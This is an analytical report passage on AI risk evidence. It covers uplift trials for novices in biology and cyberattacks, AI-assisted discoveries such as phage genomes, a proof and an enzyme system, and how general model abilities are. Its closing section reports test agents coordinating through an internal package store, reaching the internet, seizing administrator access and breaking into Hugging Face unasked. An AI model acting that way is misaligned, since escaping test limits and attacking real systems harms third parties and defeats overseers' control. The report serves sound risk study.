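Other researchers have found similar gains on biology tasks that people do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study of 57 novices, ten of them from subjects such as English and philosophy and the rest with technical backgrounds. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models alone did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Scale AI, which ran the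 study with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found an exception on one task where it had given participants a key reference paper, which probably reduced how much the models added. Some of a model's value to a novice may therefore lie in finding the right document, which a persistent person could do without it.

Developers also run their own trials. Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 used much newer models than RAND tested. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for making a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group of six people with only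 the internet. No participant wrote a workable protocol, and the best had two critical failures. In five runs without a human, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0.

These averages are hard to translate into risk because one fatal mistake is enough to make a protocol fail. If, for illustration, the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 6.6 would mean a flawless protocol about once in 3,700 attempts, and an average of 4.3 about once in 140. At 1.8, the level Anthropic had said it would consider notable, about one attempt in seven would be flawless. Real mistakes aren't independent, so these figures are only rough. But a model can improve a great deal while everybody still fails, and then another improvement of about the same size can make success fairly common.

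Amazon's trial had a more reassuring result for biology. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of them at the company, had 527 people with little relevant training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had an unreleased frontier model from the start, some had only the internet, and some began with the internet and then revised their plans with the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard. The researchers report that Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a retest.

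Experts who reviewed the plans judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in 19% of cases in biology and 69% in chemistry, but the model did not materially improve the plans in either field. Experts can rate a model's advice highly even when it does little for the people who receive it, perhaps because recipients could have found enough on the internet or couldn't use the advice.

Amazon's finding in biology seems to conflict with AISI's, although both trials tested only written work. The trials used different models, and AISI asked for one laboratory protocol while Amazon asked for a plan covering a whole attack. Amazon's double requirement also makes false alarms less likely but some moderate effects easier to miss. Uplift evidently varies too much across biological writing tasks for a single figure to describe it.

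### Eight weeks in a laboratory

From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site tested 153 novices in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to find out whether people could do the work, not just describe it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) call this the largest and longest trial of its kind. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Each attended up to 39 four-hour sessions.

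The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out their own methods and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks.

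Seventy-seven people had the internet and the leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added when they came out in August. The models ran without their safety filters. The other 76 people had the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the work saw coded samples from both groups mixed together, so they couldn't tell who had used a model.

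Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters, or they might have more than doubled it.

There were some signs of a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference, though this was one of many comparisons. The model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that models multiplied the success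 rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some positive effect at about 86%.

Between the second week and the eighth, the people who had the models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

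AISI's own laboratory studies sound more worrying. AISI reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that people who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. But nobody randomly assigned people to consult it more, and a persistent person may both ask more questions and be more likely to succeed for other reasons. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the cell-growing task and did not find it.

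### Why the two results can both be right

AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 and Active Site's lack of a significant effect are harder to reconcile than their wide intervals suggest. At the top of Active Site's interval, about 17% of the model group would have completed the core tasks, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3. That is barely inside AISI's range of 2.8 to 7.9. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the laboratory work by 4.7, a trial the size of Active Site's would have detected the effect about nine times out of ten, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the difference.

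The main difference between these experiments is whether they test writing a protocol or carrying one out. A model could greatly improve people's protocols without producing a visible effect in the laboratory. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of people can write a feasible protocol with the internet and 34% can with a model, and that one in ten of those with a feasible protocol can carry it out. The share who complete the work then rises from 1% to 3.4%. The proportional increase is the same, but in two groups of 77 it means about one success against two or three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

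The usual explanation for why so few people get from the protocol to the result is that they lack hands-on skill. Much laboratory know-how, such as how to keep a sample uncontaminated or recognise healthy cells by sight, is tacit: people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may convey this better than reading text, which would account for YouTube's popularity. Anthropic cautions that even a perfect score in its protocol trial would leave a significant gap between protocol and execution, because the work is difficult for experts too.

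However, the trial gives some reason to doubt that tacit skill was the main obstacle. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it requires tacit skill, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, a task that begins with choosing the right pieces and method at a computer. Models should be good at making those choices, but in mid-2025 they often got them wrong.

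In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, reported what went wrong in this task. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the model group had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them had succeeded, a success rate of 21% for the hands-on part. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used a correct combination and method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate to 41% (12 of 29).

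The true hands-on success rate may be lower than 41%, since people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, bad advice accounts for a substantial share of the failures that looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that new trials could find more uplift. Novices may still follow correct advice incorrectly, and better models cannot remove a lack of practice, but they can remove the obstacle of bad advice.

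The trial was also too small to reliably detect moderate effects. Active Site had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. Hong and colleagues calculate that with so few successes, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which novices used OpenAI's o1 model to help them make insulin in bacteria, had no more than ten participants and could have detected only a very large effect.

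### What a null result for an old model is worth

Some people take Active Site's result as confirmation that a lack of practical skill still keeps novices from making biological weapons. Others reply that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further and argues that existing models could already guide motivated users to develop such weapons. Its evidence is examples of the guidance models give, which bear on whether the information is available. Active Site measured whether beginners could act on that information, and few could with the models of that summer.

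The trial's null result should reassure someone who feared a large effect from those models more than someone who feared a small one. Suppose an observer thought there was a 30% chance that the models tripled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, and otherwise expected no effect. If the trial had a 5% chance of a false alarm, its null result should lower that probability to about 11%. If the observer had instead feared a doubling of the odds, the result should lower the probability only to about 22%.

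Neither calculation applies to the models of late 2026. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Developers had replaced their models several more times by December.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 people and models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Access to a model made little statistically significant difference to whether people could complete a whole attack, and hardly anyone completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, novices' completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with a model, compared with 5 points for people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the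 first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models helped them get started. Half of the people with AI access had a request refused, which slowed some of them down.

The pattern resembles Active Site's, in that models helped people in the early stages but had little effect on whether they finished. This work required no manual skill, however, so a lack of it cannot be the only reason that people with models fail to finish. Long sequences of steps are hard for beginners even at a keyboard. RAND published the result in May 2026, a month after Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a small company by itself. A novice needs much less skill when a model can carry out the attack than when they have to follow its advice.

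No model can yet do laboratory work without equipment and somebody or something to operate it. Physical obstacles therefore give more lasting protection in biology than in cybersecurity. The evidence supports the fairly narrow reassurance that models from mid-2025 did not make beginners much more likely to complete complicated laboratory work within eight weeks. The protection from those models' mistakes was temporary, and much of it may already be gone.

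Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They also start with more of the practical skills that a model cannot supply.

Anthropic has run a similar test on a harmless problem, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. In an exercise it described in June 2026, Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave every team Claude Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists.

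Each exercise had only five or six teams, so neither ranking means much. Because no team worked without AI, the exercises can't show how much the model added, or whether general biologists would have matched the specialists without it. In the second exercise, seven of the nine people who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. That is only their impression, and participants in Active Site's trial formed opposite impressions depending on whether they had a model to use.

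### A trial that would settle more

A better laboratory trial would need more people. If 6.6% of the internet group completed the work, as in Active Site's trial, researchers would need over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Easier tasks or more time would reduce the number needed, because a trial in which nearly everybody fails provides little information. A main measure that counts progress through the steps would also reduce it, provided that the researchers chose the measure in advance.

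Adding a group that has no model but receives a correct protocol written by experts would also help. If this group failed as often as the others, hands-on skill would be the main obstacle, and better advice from future models would not help novices much. If it did far better than the internet group, knowledge would be the obstacle, and a model that gave equally good advice could remove it. Neither AISI's result nor Active Site's shows which is the case. Including some participants with a year or two of laboratory experience would show whether the main obstacle is different for them.

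Researchers could keep the results current by repeating the same harmless task as new models appear, each time assigning people at random to an older or a newer model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design in AI research. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

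The laboratory version would be slower and more expensive, and developers may be reluctant to run it. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. That is reasonable for any single release, but comparing old and new models can reveal a trend only if somebody keeps running the comparison. Measuring how much people gain from AI in total would still require a group without any model.

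## Scientific discoveries by specialised tools and by general models

Unlike uplift trials, AI-assisted discoveries rarely have a control group. A laboratory or company announces one success, and readers have to work out how much of it to credit to the AI, how much to the people who ran it, and how many failures came first.

A discovery made with AI is evidence of danger if the ability that produced it would also ease a bottleneck for somebody trying to cause harm. Judging this means separating what the AI system did from what people, laboratories and other software did.

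### Specialised tools and the people who ran them

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Determining the shape of one protein in a laboratory can take months or years. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold relied on human work before and after its predictions. Its developers trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over about five decades, and biologists still decide which protein is worth studying and how to use the prediction. Knowing a protein's shape doesn't by itself give anyone a drug or a poison. AlphaFold might save time for an expert who already has a harmful project and needs a particular structure, but it can't help anyone choose a project.

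Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, showed how easily people can turn a specialised tool to a harmful purpose. The company had a model that proposed molecules for treating disease. For a Swiss conference on the security risks of new science, the researchers had it propose toxic molecules instead. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including several known nerve agents that were not in its training data. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so these known agents are the best sign that the predictions had some validity.

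The company's chemists already had the software and the toxicity data, and they knew how to read the output. Nearly all the work of making a weapon remained. Someone would still have to work out how to make a molecule, obtain controlled ingredients, survive making it, and deliver it. Known nerve agents are also deadly enough that a group unable to make them would gain little from a list of new ones. The list would be more useful to a state with a chemical weapons programme, which can already carry out the other steps. The demonstration is therefore fairly strong evidence that the tool's owners can easily repurpose it, but weak evidence that doing so would help anyone else.

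### Sixteen working viruses

The virus genomes published in August 2026 went further, because researchers made them and they worked. The researchers used genome language models, which *AI Generates Viral Genomes* describes as similar in design to chatbots but trained on DNA sequences instead of text. The models generate new sequences the way a chatbot generates sentences.

Designing a whole genome is hard because the parts depend on one another. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single mutation can disable even the simplest genomes, which is why most earlier designers worked on individual genes or small groups of them. King's team started from ΦX174, a bacteriophage (or phage, a virus that infects bacteria) with only about 5,400 letters of DNA. They used genome language models to generate thousands of candidate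 genomes, had nearly 300 of them synthesised, and tested those. Sixteen produced working phages. Using an electron microscope, the team confirmed that one of the 16 packages its DNA with a protein from a distantly related virus, so the models had done more than make small changes to ΦX174.

According to CSIS, the work also required expert researchers, specially tuned models, software to filter the candidates, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. The screening was important because only about 5% of the tested designs worked. If each design had an independent 5% chance of working, a team that could test only ten would have about a 40% chance of getting a working phage. With the nearly 300 tests that were run, at least one success was practically certain.

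It is also hard to tell how much the models contributed. ΦX174 is already a working phage, so some altered versions of it would work too, no matter how the changes were chosen. On PREreview, a site for open reviews, a reviewer of the 2025 preprint praised the laboratory work but objected that the researchers had not compared the models with explicit baselines. If a simpler method of altering ΦX174 had produced, say, ten working phages out of 300, the models' contribution would look much smaller than if it had produced none.

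All 16 phages infect bacteria, not people. King (2025) explained that the team chose phages because they are useful and because they are safe and feasible to test. That second reason limits what the result shows about dangerous viruses, because researchers can test a phage by adding it to bacteria and seeing whether they die, but they have no comparably quick and safe way to test whether a virus would spread among people. CSIS concludes that the work hardly supports the idea that a novice or a rogue agent will soon be able to make biological weapons, but that AI may strengthen a well-resourced laboratory or an insider with technical skills.

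### A proof that nobody had understood

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns a kind of puzzle about colouring a map. Some pairs of regions share a rule, and for each colour given to one region, the rule permits exactly one colour for the other. The aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible.

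If some colouring satisfies every rule, it can be found easily by picking a colour for one region, following the rules from there, and starting again with another colour if they clash. The puzzle becomes much harder when even a few rules conflict. Suppose a map is known to be one of two kinds. Either some colouring satisfies at least 99% of the rules, or no colouring satisfies more than 1%. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, even deciding which kind it is is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless one also exists for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The same is conjectured however close the two figures are to 100% and 0%.

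The result matters because many practical problems are too hard to solve exactly, so people use methods that get close to the best answer. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that doing even slightly better than one of the main methods of this kind is NP-hard for a whole series of problems. The theorem mostly describes what algorithms cannot do, so it gives nobody a harmful tool. It is relevant to danger as evidence of the model's ability to reason.

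That ability is considerable. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that the paper introduces a completely new mathematical code. She also found it so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. The day after the release, people understood the proofs of hardly any of its 372 results. This doesn't cast doubt on the Unique Games result, because the release includes a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step.

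Some of the other results have no such version. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results "could have issues". *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts and that OpenAI withdrew three and corrected 14 the next day because of errors with plus and minus signs. Those 17 are only 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the errors show how much confidence in a proof like this depends on the checker.

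Meanwhile, Dor Minzer of MIT and two graduate students had proved a related but weaker statement, and they published their 95-page paper on September 14 after hearing rumours about OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes their work as a milestone in its own right. OpenAI's result is stronger, and Moshkovitz said that people in the field had not been developing its central construction.

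OpenAI credits the manuscripts to an unreleased internal model. The model may have had extra training in mathematics, so its success is weaker evidence about the products people can buy. Some evidence suggests that such training isn't essential. In May, OpenAI credited a general-purpose reasoning model with a proof that overturned a 1946 geometry conjecture, according to MITSMR Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also covers a wide range of fields, from sphere packing and error-correcting codes to group theory and quantum games. But all of these problems are precisely stated, and a model that solves them may still be poor at work that requires first deciding what the problem is.

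### An enzyme system and a dispute over who found it

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude, a general model, had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of phages. The system contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats. This layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

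*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's scientists wrote one research brief asking for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. For each task, one agent did the work and another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to people for review.

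One agent made the discovery on a detour, when it noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional software misses this kind of finding. Such software sorts sequences by predefined features, so an oddity outside those features goes unnoticed until an expert happens to look.

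People did all of the laboratory work. They found that cells transcribe the repeats into a set of short RNAs, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs. The agents found something worth investigating, but nobody yet knows what it does or whether it can edit genes. The laboratory does not handle pathogens that can infect humans, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

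The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had studied the same enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed the claim that the discovery was independent. He had described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude, according to *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that his team had worked on the system for four years, often using Claude, and that he suspected this had helped the model. By October, he was calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search.

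Anthropic states in its announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". The company also told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. The Irish Times carried that story as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

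How much the case shows about AI depends on who is right. If the Copenhagen data reached the model, the agents may have recognised something they had in effect already seen. If Anthropic's scientists steered the search towards these enzymes, the agents were fast and useful assistants but not independent discoverers. If neither happened, the agents found on their own something that specialists had considered worth four years' work, and the overlap would count in their favour because it suggests that the finding is real.

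The record of the search partly supports Anthropic's account, since an agent came across the repeats while working on something else. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model's training could also have guided the search. Comparing 21 hours with four years is misleading because the Copenhagen team spent those years studying the system, and Anthropic has yet to do most of that work.

### Telling a narrow success from a general one

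Any of these results could come from a specialised tool or a general model, and six questions help to tell which.

It matters whether the system was specially trained for the task. If it was, success shows that the training worked but is weak evidence of how the system would do on other tasks. It also matters who chose the problem, since researchers tend to pick problems that suit their tools and announce the ones that worked. OpenAI's 372 results would be stronger evidence of capability if the model had attempted 400 problems than if it had attempted 40,000.

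A third question is how much people steered the model. Steering can be obvious, as when an expert corrects the model halfway through, or less visible, as when someone decides which data to search and which of 19 reports to pursue. An expert may barely notice making such decisions, but a beginner might get every one wrong.

A system can achieve much more when its answers can be checked automatically. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a better than 99% chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts. A program that can check the answers will pick out the right ones with little effort. Without one, somebody has to find about five good answers among 5,000, most of which may look plausible. Developers can also use the checker to train the next model. Proofs have this advantage over new enzymes, as do many cyberattacks, because an attacker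 can usually see at once whether a break-in has worked.

The fifth question is whether physical work remains to be done. This tells us less about how general the ability is than about how far it is from any harm. The last and most direct question is whether the same model succeeds in other areas.

| Question | Toxic molecules (2022) | Phage genomes (2026) | Unique Games proof (2026) | Enzyme system (2026) |
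|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special training? | Yes, for drug discovery | Yes, on DNA, with further tuning for the task | Unclear, as the model is unreleased | General model, though Anthropic also trains it in biology |
| Who chose the problem? | The researchers | The researchers | Khot posed it in 2002 | Scientists chose the type of enzyme and an agent chose what to follow up |
| How much did people steer? | Heavily | Heavily, through tuning, filtering and selection | OpenAI credits the model with the manuscript | Anthropic reports one brief and no input for 21.5 hours, which Mestre doubts |
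| Can software check the answer? | No, it only predicts toxicity | No, a laboratory must test it | Yes, with Lean | No, people reviewed the reports |
| Does physical work remain? | Nearly all of it | The team did it, with DNA synthesis and screening | None | Most of it, as the function is unknown |
| Does the same model succeed elsewhere? | No | Only with DNA | Across much of mathematics | Yes, and related models do well in cyber tests |

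The proof is the most impressive result, but it comes from the kind of task that suits AI best. The enzyme search was closer to ordinary research because it had an open-ended goal and no automatic check. That makes it better evidence of general ability, even though its result is much less certain. The phage genome work is the only one of the four cases in which people had made a working biological product, and it depended most on experts and equipment.

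None of the four would be much use to an untrained person who wanted to cause harm. For a trained biologist, the enzyme search is more relevant than it looks, even though its result was harmless, because many kinds of research, including harmful ones, require reading huge amounts of data and noticing what is odd.

### The case for general ability

The strongest evidence that today's models are general is that one model family succeeds at unrelated tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The engineer Carter Church used the same model to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, according to AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers,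 told AFP in October that people using AI had solved most of the list since mid-September. GPT-6 Astra also broke into AISI's hardest simulated network.

The ciphers are particularly useful evidence because nobody had published the solutions, so the model could not have memorised them. A company is also unlikely to have trained a model specially to read Napoleonic letters. The skill probably came from abilities the model developed through training for other purposes. If so, it may have further abilities, including harmful ones, that nobody has thought to test for.

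But these three successes are less independent than they look, because in each the model can check whether its attempt is working: a proof holds together, a deciphered letter becomes readable French, and a break-in gives access. They may all reflect one broad ability to keep trying until something succeeds. That ability is general and worrying, but it doesn't mean the model is good at everything.

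General models can also make up for abilities they lack by operating specialised tools. In one set of experiments, Claude designed binders, which are small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude chose where on each target to bind, used existing open-source design tools to work out the proteins' shapes, and screened the candidates. Laboratory tests confirmed that some of the binders worked, and on some targets Claude did better than human experts.

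Claude had help that an ordinary user doesn't have. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Anthropic supplied a protocol of about 16,000 words and up to 12,500 hours of time on advanced chips. Using all of that time in the 48-hour session would have required about 260 chips running continuously.

NVIDIA advertises a service through which scientists describe a task in ordinary language and Claude runs the specialised models for them, including Evo 2, a genome language model. Specialised tools used to be safer partly because only specialists could operate them, and services like this weaken that protection. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that some experts see single-purpose systems such as AlphaFold, which do not plan and act for themselves, as the future. Much of the distinction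 between these systems and agents disappears when an agent can run them.

An agent that can run a tool may still use it badly. Anthropic's *agents in biology* describes how small errors can invalidate an agent's work, for example if it takes coordinates from the wrong version of a genome or treats a partial genome as complete. An expert might spot the mistake, but a beginner would probably accept the wrong answer.

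### The case against

Models mostly don't do well at ordinary paid work yet, which suggests they are less general than their best results imply. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. People judge how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

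The best model, at 41.3%, therefore falls short on nearly three projects in five. GPT-6 Astra, which solved mathematical problems that few people alive could attempt, falls short on almost four in five. The best agent managed only 2.5% in October 2025, so the top score has risen about 16-fold in a year. The case that AI is still narrow, as far as it rests on these scores, is weaker than it was a year earlier and may be weaker again by next year.

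Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it reports that none met its standard for employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious flaw in a system that has to check itself.

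Epoch AI's study also shows that a single score can be misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on the group's benchmark index, but when people graded the real tasks by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The study covers only one employer's work, and its standard is demanding, since work can be useful without being good enough for Epoch AI to publish. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

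The evidence suggests that current models are general in the sense that a single model can do well in many unrelated fields without special tools for each, but that they cannot do everything a competent professional can. They do best when a task is clearly defined and they can check their own progress, and worst when the task requires judging what matters.

### Why narrow or uneven ability can still be dangerous

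Harm requires only the abilities on one threat pathway, not general ability, and a person or another tool can supply whatever the model lacks. This unevenness is therefore not reassuring, though sceptics sometimes argue that a system that can't do a freelancer's job can hardly threaten a country.

An average score across many kinds of work can't show whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a harmful task needs five out of ten skills, in sequence. One model succeeds half the time at each of the ten skills. Another always succeeds at the five the task needs and never at the other five, so both average 50%. If the steps are independent and the model gets one try at each, the first model completes the task about 3% of the time and the second completes it every time. But if the task needed even one skill that the second model lacks, that model would always fail unless somebody else filled the gap.

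Reliability also matters less to an attacker than to an employer. A company that hires a freelancer needs that project done properly. A criminal who has a 10% chance of breaking into any one company can try 30 companies and has about a 96% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent. This works only when failures use few resources and don't get the attacker caught. Online failures often use few resources, but each failure in a laboratory uses up materials and time, which is one reason the phage team needed so much equipment.

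For the same reason, a specialised tool that does only one thing can be dangerous if that thing was the obstacle. The 2022 demonstration and the phage genomes both suggest that such a tool would be most useful to an organisation that already has experts, equipment and materials but is stuck on the design. The danger from a narrow tool will therefore usually come from a few capable people, whereas a general model can also help many less capable people.

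Specialised tools may have weaker safeguards too. A chatbot can refuse a request because the user has explained what they want, but a model that receives a DNA sequence or a list of chemical properties has much less information about the user's intent. Bettelheim and Owens cite researchers from Johns Hopkins, Stanford, Oxford and other universities who warn that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. As a precaution, however, the creators of the Evo genome models left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data.

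The weaknesses that Epoch AI found would hinder some harmful projects more than others. Designing an entirely new kind of weapon takes original ideas, good judgement about which results matter and a willingness to abandon a first attempt, so a model that lacks these would be of little help. Using a known method of attack requires much less, particularly when the attacker can see immediately whether each step has worked. Serious harm from uneven models is therefore most likely to appear first in cybersecurity, where the methods are often known, feedback is quick and no physical work is needed.

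## Incidents in which models attacked real systems during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. By the end of September, Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Google had also disclosed cases in which models took unauthorised action against real targets during tests.

There are now several real examples of dangerous AI, but what happened in each case depended on the models' capabilities and tendencies, and on how well people had secured the test.

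Two detailed accounts of the Hugging Face incident came out on August 26. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did and the reasons they gave. It was written by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

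### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag tasks in which an agent must retrieve hidden text, the flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block hacking, as is usual in such tests. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store.

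Many of the tasks may be impossible. ExploitGym estimates that the specified weakness doesn't allow a successful attack in 30% to 40% of them, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. About 95% of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

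The first signs of trouble came two months earlier, during training. On May 12, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By May 26, agents had used the store to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the store. A security alert the next day led staff to the agents' messages, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI then discovered the break-in and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. It resumed testing on July 7.

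This time OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task discovered that others were using the same store and left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

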